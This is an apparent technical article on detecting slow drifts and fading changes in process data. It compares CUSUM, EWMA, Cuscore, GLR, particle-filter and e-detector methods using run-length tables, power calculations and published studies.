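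The cube root also limits the benefit of more frequent readings. Suppose an analyst takes ten readings in the time one used to take, and the new readings are independent and just as noisy as the old. A step still needs about the same number of readings, so the detector finds it in about a tenth of the time. A drift, however, now moves only a tenth as far between readings, so the detector needs 4.6 times as many readings and takes 46 percent of the original time.

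Hüselitz, Li and Munk (2025), in *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression*, reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. They consider n readings spread evenly over a fixed period and ask how precisely any online method can locate a change, as a fraction of that period. The best possible error shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n for a jump, but only in proportion to the cube root of log(n)/n for a change of slope. With the whole record available, the rates are 1/n and the cube root of 1/n. Hindsight therefore removes only the logarithm, so much of the difficulty of slow trends comes from the weak evidence at their start rather than the need to decide in real time.

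Extra protection against false alarms adds proportionally little delay in detecting a drift. By the cube-root law, raising ARL0 from 500 to 10,000 lengthens the delay by 14 percent. The version with log(ARL0/n) gives an increase of 30 percent for θ = 0.01, from 51 observations to 67. For a one-sigma step, the exact CUSUM delay rises by 67 percent over the same range of ARL0.

### Where the cube-root law fails

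The law describes how the best delay scales when ARL0 is very large. When ARL0 is smaller, real charts can have shorter delays than it predicts. For θ = 0.01 and an ARL0 of 500, the law gives 72 observations, while numerical calculations for standard charts give about 50. As with steps, charts can signal sooner because the chance of a false alarm within any 50 observations is about one in ten, so a detector can signal when the likelihood ratio is around 10 rather than 500.

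The discrepancy grows as the drift slows. R Documentation's *xDewma.arl*, a help page for control-chart software, reprints average run lengths for three EWMA charts with an ARL0 of 500. At a drift of θ = 0.0001, the charts take an average of 482, 460 and 424 observations to signal, far below the 1,551 given by the law.

These figures are unimpressive because the charts would have signaled after 500 observations on average without any drift. After 424 observations the mean has moved by only 0.04σ, and most alarms around that time are false alarms that happen to occur during a real drift. An analyst who received one would have almost no reason to believe that the process had changed. At an ARL0 of 500, the same problem affects every drift slower than about θ = 0.0005, because the delay predicted by the cube-root law is then longer than the average wait for a false alarm.

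A larger ARL0 remedies this. With an ARL0 of 10,000, the version with log(ARL0/n) gives a delay of about 1,100 observations for θ = 0.0001, by which time the mean has moved 0.11σ. An alarm would then be informative, because the probability of a false alarm within the same period is only about one in ten. But 1,100 observations take about three years to collect at one per day, or 92 years at one per month.

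A detector may catch a slow drift when the mean has moved only slightly relative to σ, but this is useful only if the record is long enough and the baseline stays valid throughout. The ideal model assumes both conditions hold.

### Changes that fade

Changes that weaken over time, such as a shock that a process gradually absorbs, are the opposite extreme from a steady drift. Liang and colleagues analyse a mean that jumps and then returns towards its baseline, with the shift at the i-th observation after the change proportional to i^(−p). The evidence from that observation is then proportional to i^(−2p).

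With p = 0.2 and an initial shift of one σ, the total evidence reaches log(500) after about 33 observations, compared with 13 for a lasting one-σ step. More observations can still make up for the shrinking shift, because the total evidence grows as a power of n. At p = 0.5, the evidence from the i-th observation is proportional to 1/i, so the total grows only like log(n).

Logarithmic growth means that each doubling of the record adds the same amount of evidence, about 0.35 for an initial shift of one σ. The second observation adds about as much as observations 501 to 1,000 together. The total would reach log(500) only after about 140,000 observations, and a chart with an ARL0 of 500 would give about 280 false alarms in that time.

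The usual bargain between false alarms and delay also breaks down. The table shows how the best delay depends on ARL0 for different paths of the mean:

| Path of the mean after the change | Total evidence grows like | Best delay grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | an exponential of n | log(log(ARL0)) |
| Linear drift | n³ | the cube root of log(ARL0) |
| Lasting step | n | log(ARL0) |
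| Shift fading as i^(−0.2) | n^0.6 | log(ARL0) to the power 1.67 |
| Shift fading as i^(−0.5) | log(n) | a power of ARL0 itself |

In every row but the last, a user can make false alarms far rarer with only a moderate increase in delay. In the last row, the delay rises as a power of ARL0, so requiring stronger evidence lengthens the wait disproportionately. The theorem excludes this case, and Liang and colleagues warn that detection then performs extremely poorly.

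A change of this kind can be detected if it starts out large. With an initial shift of three σ, the first two observations together provide more than log(500) of evidence on average. But a detector that misses the early observations gains little from later ones. If the shift fades faster, the total evidence approaches a finite limit, and when that limit is low, more data will not reveal the change.

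## How long do standard charts take to signal a slow drift?

Most published run lengths are for step changes. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that a gradual change may also cause a genuine alarm, and calculated run lengths under a linear trend for some well-known procedures. Later work covers more charts and slopes. A well-tuned chart signals a drift of θ = 0.01 after 50 to 60 observations, when the mean has moved by a little over half a σ. For much slower drifts, the published averages overstate how well the charts perform.

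### How the charts follow a drifting mean

An EWMA averages old observations with new ones, so during an upward drift its expected value is always below the current mean. Suppose the mean is θt at observation t. Once the drift has lasted long enough for the starting value to have almost no weight left,

```
expected EWMA ≈ θt − θ(1 − λ)/λ
```

The second term is the lag. The data in the EWMA have an average age of (1 − λ)/λ observations, and the mean rises by θ with each observation. With λ = 0.1 the average age is 9 observations, so at θ = 0.01 the EWMA trails the mean by 0.09σ. With λ = 0.03 the average age is 32 observations and the lag is 0.32σ.

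A long memory therefore slows the chart down, but it also allows much narrower control limits, which matter more for slow drifts. The table shows when the expected EWMA crosses its upper limit if we ignore noise. All four charts have an ARL0 of 500.

| λ | Upper limit | Crossing at θ = 0.1 | Crossing at θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shewhart) | 3.09σ | 31 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 1.77σ | 19 | 179 |
| 0.1 | 0.65σ | 14 | 74 |
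| 0.03 | 0.30σ | 15 | 57 |

In a CUSUM, each observation changes the sum by x − k, which averages θt − k during a drift. This is negative until the mean has risen above the allowance k, so for the first k/θ observations the sum has no tendency to rise. With k = 0.25 and θ = 0.01, this period lasts 25 observations. After it, the increments themselves keep growing, and the expected sum rises with the square of the time since the mean passed k. Ignoring noise again, the sum reaches the threshold h after about

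```
k/θ + √(2h/θ)   observations
```

For k = 0.25 and h = 8, the time to signal is 25 + 40 = 65 observations at θ = 0.01. As the drift slows, the first term grows faster than the second, accounting for 250 of 376 observations at θ = 0.001 and 2,500 of 2,900 at θ = 0.0001.

### The calculated run lengths

Noise can push a chart over its limit long before its expected value gets there, so the average time to signal has to be computed numerically. F. F. Gan's method starts far into the drift, where the mean is so high that treating it as constant makes no difference, and calculates the ordinary average run length from every value the chart might have at that point. It then works back to the start of the drift one observation at a time. At each step, the average run length from a given value is one observation plus the average of the run lengths already calculated for the chart's possible next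 values. Knoth outlines this method in *xDcusum.arl*, a help page for control-chart software, and Gan (1996) gives an algorithm for the CUSUM in *Average Run Lengths for Cumulative Sum Control Charts Under Linear Trend*.

The next table uses four sets of calculations reprinted in Knoth's software manual. The rows with an ARL0 of 465 come from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991). The EWMA results with an ARL0 of 500 come from Gan (1991), and the CUSUM results with an ARL0 of 737 come from Gan (1992). The last four rows are from Zou, Liu and Wang (2009).

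| Chart | ARL0 | θ = 0.0001 | θ = 0.0005 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 465 | – | – | – | 96.0 | 19.1 |
| Shewhart with 4-of-5 rule | 465 | – | – | – | 73.3 | 15.5 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.5 | 465 | – | – | – | 71.2 | 14.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.133 | 465 | – | – | – | 54.2 | 13.1 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.676 | 500 | 482 | – | 289 | 81.7 | 17.0 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.047 | 500 | 424 | – | 185 | 52.7 | 15.3 |
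| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 475 | 261 | 187 | 52.0 | 15.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25 | about 1,730 | – | 345 | 231 | 56.9 | 15.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.75 | about 1,730 | – | 470 | 317 | 69.3 | 14.2 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.035 | about 1,730 | – | 317 | 215 | 55.6 | 15.5 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.23 | about 1,730 | – | 440 | 297 | 66.1 | 13.8 |

Only charts with the same ARL0 are comparable. The charts with an ARL0 of 465 or 500 are also two-sided, while the others detect only upward changes and so have no false alarms for downward changes.

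The choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA matters little. Zou and colleagues calculated that at θ = 0.0005 the long-memory EWMA takes 317 observations to signal, 8 percent fewer than the 345 for the CUSUM with k = 0.25. At θ = 0.01 the difference is about one observation. Even the EWMA's small lead is partly because the CUSUM, unlike the EWMA, starts from its worst value, zero.

Tuning matters much more. Raising k from 0.25 to 0.75 adds 125 observations to the CUSUM's average time to signal at θ = 0.0005 and 12 at θ = 0.01. The larger k is faster for steep drifts, but only by about one observation at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 1. An analyst who doesn't know how steep a drift will be therefore risks little by tuning for small changes. Gan's EWMAs follow the same pattern. At θ = 0.001, the one with λ = 0.047 signals after 185 observations, over 100 sooner than the one with λ = 0.676.

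The plain Shewhart chart takes 96 observations to signal at θ = 0.01, nearly twice as long as the best EWMA with the same ARL0. Adding a rule about successive points can remove about half of this difference. The 4-of-5 rule signals when four of five successive points lie beyond a nearer limit on the same side. Aerne and colleagues widened the outer limit to 3.42σ and the nearer one to 1.14σ so that the rule wouldn't add false alarms. This chart takes 73.3 observations, about as long as an EWMA with λ = 0.5. A chart with a rule for ten successive points on the same side takes 75.2. The abstract of *Run length comparisons of shewhart x̄ charts and most powerful test charts* (2001) also reports that such rules help with small shifts and trends, and that charts without them are slightly better for large shifts.

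Two of the CUSUMs in the table have the same allowance, k = 0.25, but different thresholds. The higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, raising ARL0 from 737 to about 1,730, but the chart then takes roughly a tenth longer to signal at θ = 0.01 and about a quarter longer at θ = 0.001.

### When chance triggers the alarm

For Gan's CUSUM, the noise-free formula and the calculated averages diverge as the drift slows. The last column gives the chance that the same chart would have produced a false alarm by the time in the third column if nothing had changed, assuming that false alarms arrive at a constant average rate.

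| Slope θ | Noise-free time to the threshold | Calculated average run length | Mean's shift by then | Chance of a false alarm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 15.0 | 1.5σ | 2% |
| 0.01 | 65 | 52.0 | 0.52σ | 7% |
| 0.001 | 376 | 187 | 0.19σ | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 2,900 | 475 | 0.05σ | 47% |

At θ = 0.1, the drift carries the sum to the threshold almost by itself. At θ = 0.001, the mean has moved by only 0.19σ, on average, when the alarm comes. This is less than the allowance of 0.25σ, so the sum still tends to fall at that point. Many of these alarms therefore need a chance run of unusually high observations, though the drift makes such a run more likely.

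The average of 475 observations at θ = 0.0001 has little to do with detection. As the slope approaches zero, the average run length of any chart, including Gan's EWMAs, approaches its ARL0. A finite average therefore doesn't imply that a chart can detect anything. An alarm that ignores the data and goes off at random, with a chance of 1 in 500 at each observation, has an average run length of 500 under every drift.

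Comparing charts with the same ARL0 shows which chart signals first, but not whether an alarm is good evidence of a drift. Choosing a threshold by its average run length can also lead to the wrong choice. For a very slow drift, a low threshold gives a shorter average run length than a high one simply because it causes more false alarms.

Frisén (2011), in *Methods and evaluations for surveillance in industry, business, finance, and public health*, warns that the average run length "should be used with care" and that the performance measure should match the aim of the application. The average also hides how much individual run lengths vary. Gan (1992), in *Exact Run Length Distributions for One-Sided Exponential CUSUM Schemes*, found that run lengths were highly skewed for exponentially distributed data and concluded that the average alone can mislead.

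### Probability of detection within a fixed time

A better measure for slow drifts compares the chance of an alarm within a fixed period if the drift is real, called the *power*, with the chance of an alarm in the same period if nothing has changed. A chart is useful only if its power is much larger than its chance of a false alarm.

The false-alarm probability follows from ARL0. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for a class of detection methods that includes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the waiting time for a false alarm is close to an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm within n observations is then about

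```
1 − exp(−n / ARL0)
```

ARL0 therefore gives an almost complete description of false alarms, although the average run length is a poor measure of how charts detect slow drifts. For example, with an ARL0 of 500, the formula gives an 18 percent chance of a false alarm within 100 observations.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies the formula to patients who had suffered a heart attack. At a threshold with an ARL0 of 180 measurements, the formula predicts that 28 percent of patients whose potassium level has not changed will have a false alarm within 60 measurements. Among patients who survived, 39 percent had an alarm in that time. At a higher threshold, with an ARL0 of about 1,203, the formula predicts 5 percent, but 23 percent of survivors had an alarm. Because both observed rates exceed the predicted ones, the paper concludes that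 survivors' potassium levels change too, though apparently by less than those of patients who died.

For a linear drift, it is possible to calculate the highest power that any method can achieve. Suppose an analyst knows the slope and knows that the drift, if there is one, began at the first of n observations. The most powerful test then weights each observation by its expected shift, so the tenth observation counts ten times as much as the first. Its power is

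```
Φ( θ √(1² + 2² + ... + n²) − z )
```

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the chance of a false alarm. For n = 100, the square root is about 582. No chart with the same chance of a false alarm in those 100 observations can have more power.

The table compares this limit with the average run lengths of Gan's EWMA with λ = 0.047. In every row, the chance of a false alarm within 100 observations is 18 percent.

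| Slope θ | Mean's shift after 100 observations | Average run length of the EWMA | Highest possible power within 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01σ | 424 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.1σ | 185 | 37% |
| 0.002 | 0.2σ | 129 | 60% |
| 0.005 | 0.5σ | 77.9 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1σ | 52.7 | over 99.9% |

The EWMA's average run length is 15 percent shorter under the slowest drift than under no drift. The probabilities of an alarm are a better guide to its usefulness. Even the best possible test would signal in 20 percent of cases with this drift and 18 percent without it, so an alarm would raise the odds of a drift by less than a tenth. At θ = 0.001, an alarm could at most double the odds. At θ = 0.01, a good method is almost certain to signal, but an alarm multiplies the odds by only 5.5 because 18 percent of unchanged processes also produce one.

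With an ARL0 of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within 100 observations falls to 1 percent. The highest possible power remains above 99.9 percent at θ = 0.01 but falls to 4 percent at θ = 0.001. Over 1,000 observations, the same ARL0 gives a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and power can reach 70 percent even at θ = 0.0001.

Real charts fall short of these limits because they must allow for a change at any time. A rough calculation for Gan's CUSUM treats the chance of an alarm at each observation as one divided by the average run length for a step of the current size. At θ = 0.0001, this reproduces Gan's average run length of 475. It implies a 59 percent chance of an alarm within 500 observations with the drift, compared with 49 percent without it. The ideal test with the same chance of a false alarm would have a 73 percent chance of detecting the drift.

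Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, make detection within a set period the goal of the design. They count all alarms within the period as equally good and any alarm outside it as a miss, and they still use ARL0 to limit false alarms. For a period of one observation, the best rule is the Shewhart chart. For longer periods, the rule that maximizes their average measure of success combines the likelihood ratios for every start time within the most recent period and discards older data. Its alarm limit depends on the recent observations, because keeping promising evidence and waiting for one more value is sometimes worthwhile. Their analysis assumes that the data switch to a single known distribution, so the exact rule doesn't carry over to a drift, but the criterion does. It suits cases where an alarm after a certain date would be useless.

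### Drifts that begin later

The run lengths in the tables above are zero-state figures, which assume that the drift starts when monitoring does. The *conditional expected delay* is the average delay after a change at a given observation, excluding runs that had already produced a false alarm. In *Some Stylized Facts of the Conditional Expected Delay (CED)*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Knoth calls measures based on this delay more appropriate for evaluating detection power than the usual average run length. Knoth and colleagues note that for most conventional charts, the conditional expected delay quickly settles at a constant value as the change comes later.

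An EWMA with λ = 0.1 and limits at L = 2.7 takes only slightly longer to detect a drift that begins with the first observation than one that begins with the 51st. In simulations with 100 million runs, reported in Knoth's manual, a drift of θ = 0.1 took an average of 12.99 observations to detect with the immediate start and 12.78 with the late one. At θ = 1 the averages were 3.69 and 3.63. Fahmy and Elsayed simulated the same chart in 2006, with 10,000 runs and a drift from observation 51, and found an average of 12.97 at θ = 0.1. That is more than six of their standard errors above Knoth's figure for a late start and almost equal to his figure for an immediate one, so the discrepancy is unlikely to be due to chance.

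The CUSUM's delay shortens slightly more when the change starts later, because by then its sum is often above zero. A two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 takes 8.4 observations on average to signal a one-sigma step at start-up, and 7.7 after a long quiet period. With slower drifts, the starting position should affect an even smaller share of the delay. After 50 observations, the starting value of an EWMA with λ = 0.1 has a weight of only half a percent.

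A more serious consequence of a drift starting late is that the chart is likely to give a false alarm before it begins. With an ARL0 of 500, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 in-control observations is 63 percent. The conditional expected delay excludes runs with such alarms, but an analyst has to respond to each alarm, typically by looking for a cause, finding none and restarting the chart.

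If the analyst dismisses an alarm caused by a slow drift and restarts the chart, the restart discards the accumulated evidence but doesn't return the mean to its baseline. With Gan's CUSUM and θ = 0.001, the mean has moved by about 0.19σ at the average time of the first alarm. Even if the drift stopped there, Siegmund's formula puts the next alarm about 126 observations later on average, compared with 737 for a process in control. A continuing drift would shorten the wait further. An analyst who records dismissed alarms can therefore find evidence of a slow drift in the shrinking intervals between them, even when each alarm alone looks like chance.

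## Can a detector be designed for trends?

CUSUM and EWMA charts tuned for small steps detect slow drifts fairly well, although neither uses the fact that a drift keeps growing. Several other designs do. The simplest is a rule that signals when successive points keep rising, and the most flexible estimate the drift's start and slope from the data.

### Six rising points in a row

The trend rule signals when several successive points all rise or all fall. NAHQ's *Run chart Rules and Control Chart rules*, teaching material for healthcare quality staff, sets the number at six.

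In 1988, Davis and Woodall studied the rule under a linear drift and found it ineffective. A short calculation shows why. Six independent values from an unchanged process can come in 720 orders, and only one of them rises throughout. A drift of θ = 0.01 raises the chance of that order by about 8 percent. It lowers the chance of six falling points by about as much, so the total number of alarms hardly changes. Even at θ = 0.1, the chance of six rising points only about doubles.

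The rule compares each point with the one before it, so its chance of signaling depends on the slope, not on how far the mean has moved. After 300 observations at θ = 0.01, the mean has moved three σ from the baseline, but the rule is no more likely to signal than at the start.

However, the rule on its own gives a false alarm about every 420 observations. Adding it to a three-sigma Shewhart chart cuts ARL0 from 370 to about 200.

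Using a better test for the trend doesn't improve the Shewhart chart much either. *Run length comparisons of shewhart x̄ charts and most powerful test charts* describes as surprising its finding that plain Shewhart charts do about as well as those built on the most powerful tests for a trend.

### Weighting observations by an assumed shape

The Cuscore (cumulative score) chart replaces the CUSUM's constant target shift with an assumed path. If the mean at observation i would be δr_i after the change, the evidence from that observation is proportional to

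```
r_i (x_i − δ r_i / 2)
```

The chart adds up these terms from each possible start and signals when the largest sum exceeds a threshold. If every r_i equals 1, it is the ordinary CUSUM. For a drift with an assumed slope b, the j-th observation after the start contributes bj(x − bj/2), so later observations get more weight.

The analyst has to choose the slope b in advance, without knowing when the drift starts. A chart that tests every possible start can partly make up for a wrong slope, because a later start fits better when the assumed slope is too steep, and an earlier one fits better when it is too shallow. The table shows how much of the evidence remains, ignoring noise, and how much longer detection then takes by the cube-root law.

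| Assumed slope | Share of the evidence | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the true slope | 53% | 23% |
| Half | 91% | 3% |
| Correct | 100% | – |
| Double | 89% | 4% |
| Ten times | 33% | 45% |

The assumed slope can be wrong by a factor of two with little effect, but an error of a factor of ten matters, especially when the assumed slope is too steep.

In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) studied changes that vary at first and then settle at a lasting level. When ARL0 is very large, only that final level matters. A CUSUM assumes a final shift of δ, and a Cuscore assumes one of δR, where R is the value at which the assumed shape settles. The two charts perform equally well when the true final shift is δ(R + 1)/2, halfway between the two assumed shifts. Otherwise, the chart whose assumed shift is closer to the true one detects the change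 faster.

They also proved that a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart, which estimates the size of the change from the data, beats both charts as ARL0 grows without limit. The exceptions are changes whose final size one of the other charts has assumed exactly. Their simulations, at an ARL0 of about 870, give a less tidy ranking. One change fades to a quarter of its initial size, and the other grows by a quarter. The table gives average run lengths:

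| True change | Cuscore for fading | CUSUM | Cuscore for growth | GLR with the correct shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades from 1σ to 0.25σ | 68.9 | 128 | 160 | 126 |
| Fades from 4σ to 1σ | 4.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Grows from 0.25σ to 0.31σ | 54.5 | 94.2 | 113 | 96.6 |
| Grows from 1σ to 1.25σ | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

In the third row, the Cuscore with the wrong shape takes half as long to signal as the one with the correct shape. Its assumed final shift, 0.25σ, is much closer to the actual shift than the other chart's 1.25σ. So for small changes, assuming the right size matters more than assuming the right shape. The GLR is fastest only for the large fading change, so an ARL0 of 870 is too low for the theorem to guide the choice of chart. The theorem also doesn't cover a drift that never levels off.

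### Letting the memory adapt

An adaptive EWMA changes its weight according to how far the newest observation lies from the current average. In a common version, this error gets the usual small weight λ as long as it is below a limit c. A larger error e gets the weight

```
1 − (1 − λ) c / |e|
```

With λ = 0.03 and c = 3, an error of four σ gets a weight of 0.27, nine times the usual 0.03. The chart's memory is therefore long for small changes but shortens when changes are large.

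*Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* (Su, Shu and Tsui, 2011) calculates run lengths for such charts, and its comparison favours the adaptive version, which should help mostly with steep drifts. At θ = 0.01, the average in this example trails the next observation by only a third of a σ, and fewer than one error in 200 exceeds three σ, so the chart behaves almost exactly like a plain EWMA with λ = 0.03.

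*Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2026) places adaptive control limits on either side of an EWMA forecast of the next observation. The chart was designed for autocorrelated data and tested on moderate and large drifts. Its limits follow a slow drift upwards, although the paper describes them as more sensitive to gradual drifts. For independent data with λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the forecast stays about 0.1σ behind, which raises the chance of a signal at each point by only about 5 percent, however far the mean drifts. The trend rule fails for the same reason, since both methods compare new data with recent data instead of a fixed baseline.

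### Estimating the start and slope together

The GLR for trends requires no assumed slope. Take a candidate start k, and number the observations from there to the present as j = 1, 2, ..., m. If the mean has drifted with slope θ since then, the log-likelihood ratio against no change is

```
θ Σ j x_j − (θ²/2) Σ j²
```

This is a quadratic in θ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best-fitting slope, and substituting that slope gives the evidence for start k:

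```
θ̂ = Σ j x_j / Σ j²

G(k) = (Σ j x_j)² / (2 Σ j²),   where Σ j² = m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6
```

The chart calculates G(k) for every candidate start and signals when the largest value exceeds a threshold. A chart for upward drifts counts only starts with a positive θ̂. The GLR for steps has the same form without the weights j, so its evidence is (Σ x_j)²/(2m) and it estimates the step by the plain average.

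Take ten invented values: 0.5, −0.8, 0.2, −0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 1.6, 1.1, 2.3 and 2.3. The first four come from a process in control, and the other six from a drift of θ = 0.4. After the tenth value, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate start | Σ j x | Σ j² | Estimated slope | Evidence for a trend | Evidence for a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.6 | 204 | 0.26 | 6.78 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 44.2 | 140 | 0.32 | 6.98 | 4.80 |
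| 5 | 36.0 | 91 | 0.40 | **7.12** | 6.02 |
| 6 | 27.5 | 55 | 0.50 | 6.88 | 5.78 |
| 7 | 19.9 | 30 | 0.66 | 6.60 | **6.66** |
| 8 | 12.6 | 14 | 0.90 | 5.67 | 5.42 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 5 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 5.29 |

The trend GLR gives the correct start and a slope of 0.40. Its largest value was 1.4 after seven observations, 1.9 after eight and 4.5 after nine, so a chart with a threshold of 7 first signals at the tenth. The start is still quite uncertain. Candidates 3 to 7 all have nearly as much evidence as the best one, because an earlier start with a gentler slope fits almost as well as a later start with a steeper one.

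The step GLR finds 94 percent as much evidence, but it estimates the change as a step of 1.8σ at observation 7, two observations too late. Ignoring noise, the step that best fits any linear drift begins a third of the way through it and captures eight ninths of the evidence. By the cube-root law, losing the other ninth lengthens the delay by only about 4 percent. A trend detector therefore can't be much faster than a step detector with a well-chosen step size.

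The best step also gives a rule for tuning an ordinary CUSUM, which is to set k to a third of the shift expected at the time of the alarm. At an ARL0 of 500, k is then about 0.4 for θ = 0.1, 0.17 for θ = 0.01 and 0.06 for θ = 0.001. An analyst who doesn't know the slope to within a factor of ten can't choose k well, so the GLR is more useful in that case.

A method that estimates the change needs more evidence before it signals, because choosing the best fit from many produces more apparent changes in pure noise. In Han and Tsung's charts with an ARL0 of about 870, the CUSUM signals at a log-likelihood ratio of 5.6, and the GLR needs about 6.75. The extra evidence would lengthen the time needed to detect a drift by about 6 percent.

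*A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) describes a GLR chart for drifts. A dissertation on the same chart, *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, compares it with a CUSUM, a Cuscore and the step GLR. The drift chart requires the user to set only the control limit. When the change is a linear drift, it detects the change sooner than the step GLR over a wide range of slopes and estimates more accurately when the drift began.

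Zou and colleagues compared five charts under linear drift: the CUSUM, the EWMA, the step GLR, the trend GLR and a generalized EWMA, which runs averages with many different weights at once. As ARL0 goes to infinity, the trend GLR has the best overall performance. At practical values of ARL0, they rely on simulation and also recommend the generalized EWMA, for its balanced protection against drifts of different slopes. Han and Tsung (2004) had found similar results for steps in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*. In the limit of large ARL0, the generalized EWMA beats the CUSUM except when the true step is between about 0.78 and 1.38 times the CUSUM's target. The step GLR beats both except at the target itself.

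The step GLR may be the more practical choice for an analyst who expects a slow change but doesn't know its shape. Knoth (2023) argues in *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask* that the GLR deserves more use in routine monitoring, and finds that it outperforms a recent CUSUM variant designed for a wide range of steps.

### Why a short window misses slow drifts

A CUSUM can discard all data from before its last zero, but a GLR for trends has to keep old data because later observations may make an earlier start more plausible. Liang and colleagues give an example with exponential growth and the values 1, 0 and 10. After the second value the best candidate start is observation 2, but after the third it is observation 1. The amount of computation therefore grows with the length of the record.

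Their window-limited GLR-CUSUM reduces computation by considering only changes that start within the most recent m observations. The window has to be longer than the shortest possible detection delay for the change in question. A short window is enough for fast changes. In their simulations of exponential growth, windows of 12, 25 and 100 observations performed almost identically. For a change that slowly fades, detection was clearly slower with windows of 15 and 25 than with longer ones. Searching for the unknown growth rate added little delay compared with knowing it, as long as the window was long enough.

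Liang and colleagues applied the method to new COVID-19 cases in Wayne County, Michigan; New York City; and Hamilton County, Ohio. They estimated the baseline from the 20 days before 15 June 2021, when cases were low and flat, and allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. The detector fitted a bell-shaped wave with three unknown parameters to the most recent 20 days of data. In all three places, the statistic stayed near zero, then rose almost vertically and crossed the threshold around late July. No one knows exactly when the wave began, so the detection delay can't be measured.

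Twenty days were enough because infections multiply. The next table applies the trend GLR to a linear drift of θ = 0.001 with an ARL0 of 10,000, using the same approximations as the cube-root law:

| Window | Observations to detection | Shift of the mean by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,115 | 1.1σ |
| 50 | 717 | 0.72σ |
| 100 | 529 | 0.53σ |
| 200 | 417 | 0.42σ |
| 381 or more | 381 | 0.38σ |

A detector with a short window discards the early part of the drift before enough evidence adds up, so the mean has to move much further to trigger an alarm. If the drift levels off first, the detector may never give a meaningful alarm. Twenty observations with a shift of 0.3σ contain only 0.9 units of evidence, and the threshold here is about 9.2, so a detector would need a window of more than 200 observations to find that shift.

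With the GLR, the user doesn't have to specify a slope in advance, but setting the window still means choosing the slowest drift worth detecting.

### Changes that pass through a transition

Many gradual changes eventually stop at a new level. Moustakides and Veeravalli (2016), in *Sequentially detecting transitory changes*, derived the exactly optimal test for such changes under Lorden's worst-case criterion. It resembles a CUSUM, but each update depends on the probability distributions before, during and after the transition, and on the required ARL0. An analyst who wants fewer false alarms therefore has to recalculate the statistic as well as raise the threshold. Few people monitoring a slow social or economic change could specify all those distributions.

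*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) replaces exact knowledge with prior probabilities. The model has two or more hidden states, such as "stable" and "drifting", and each drifting state has a range of plausible slopes. A *particle filter* tracks thousands of random guesses about the current state, slope and mean. After each observation, it copies the guesses that predicted the value well and drops those that did not. The method signals when the guesses that include a change outnumber the others by a set ratio.

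Browne tested the filter on 30 simulated series in which the mean falls by 0.04σ per observation from observation 26 to 125. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the filter took an average of 22 observations to detect the start of the drift and 30 to detect its end. It gave a false alarm in one of the 30 series. Two Bayesian methods that look for sudden changes took 60 and 53 observations to detect the drift, and neither detected its end.

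The comparison favors the filter. Browne gave it the true slope to within about 10 percent, and wider ranges made it slower. The rival that took 60 observations was designed to detect an immediate jump of four σ, the full size of the eventual change. A drifting mean is closer to that jump than to the baseline only after it has moved two σ, which takes 50 observations. An ordinary CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 would need about 26 observations by the noise-free formula, with a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in the first 25. The filter's advantage is that it also estimates the slope and detects when the drift has ended, but it has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms.

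### Guarantees without a known distribution

The likelihood ratios so far assume normal data. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) require only sub-Gaussian data, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with a known σ. All bounded data qualify. Their detector compares the average before each possible change point with the average after it, so it doesn't need a known baseline mean.

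They also replace the ARL0 guarantee with a limit on the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, say 5 percent. Since any fixed threshold eventually gives a false alarm, their threshold rises with the logarithm of time. They replace the average delay with the *latency*, the delay that the detector exceeds only with a small, preset probability.

This generality lengthens the guaranteed detection delay. For 10,000 observations, a 5 percent false-alarm limit and a step of one σ, their formulas guarantee detection within about 1,130 observations, if the step follows a change-free period of the same length. A CUSUM with a known baseline and an ARL0 of 10,000 detects the same step in about 15 observations on average. The guarantee is an upper bound, and actual delays may be much shorter. But the bound grows with the inverse square of the step, so for a step of 0.1σ it exceeds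 the whole record. The theory also assumes one abrupt change between two fixed distributions, so it gives no guarantee for a drift.

An *e-detector* gives a guarantee on ARL0 under weak assumptions. Suppose that each observation y lies between 0 and 1, as a percentage or a market share does, and that its expected value in control, given all past data, is at most m0. For any b between 0 and 1/m0, the update is

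```
M_n = (1 + M_{n-1}) × (1 + b (y_n − m0)),   starting from M_0 = 0
```

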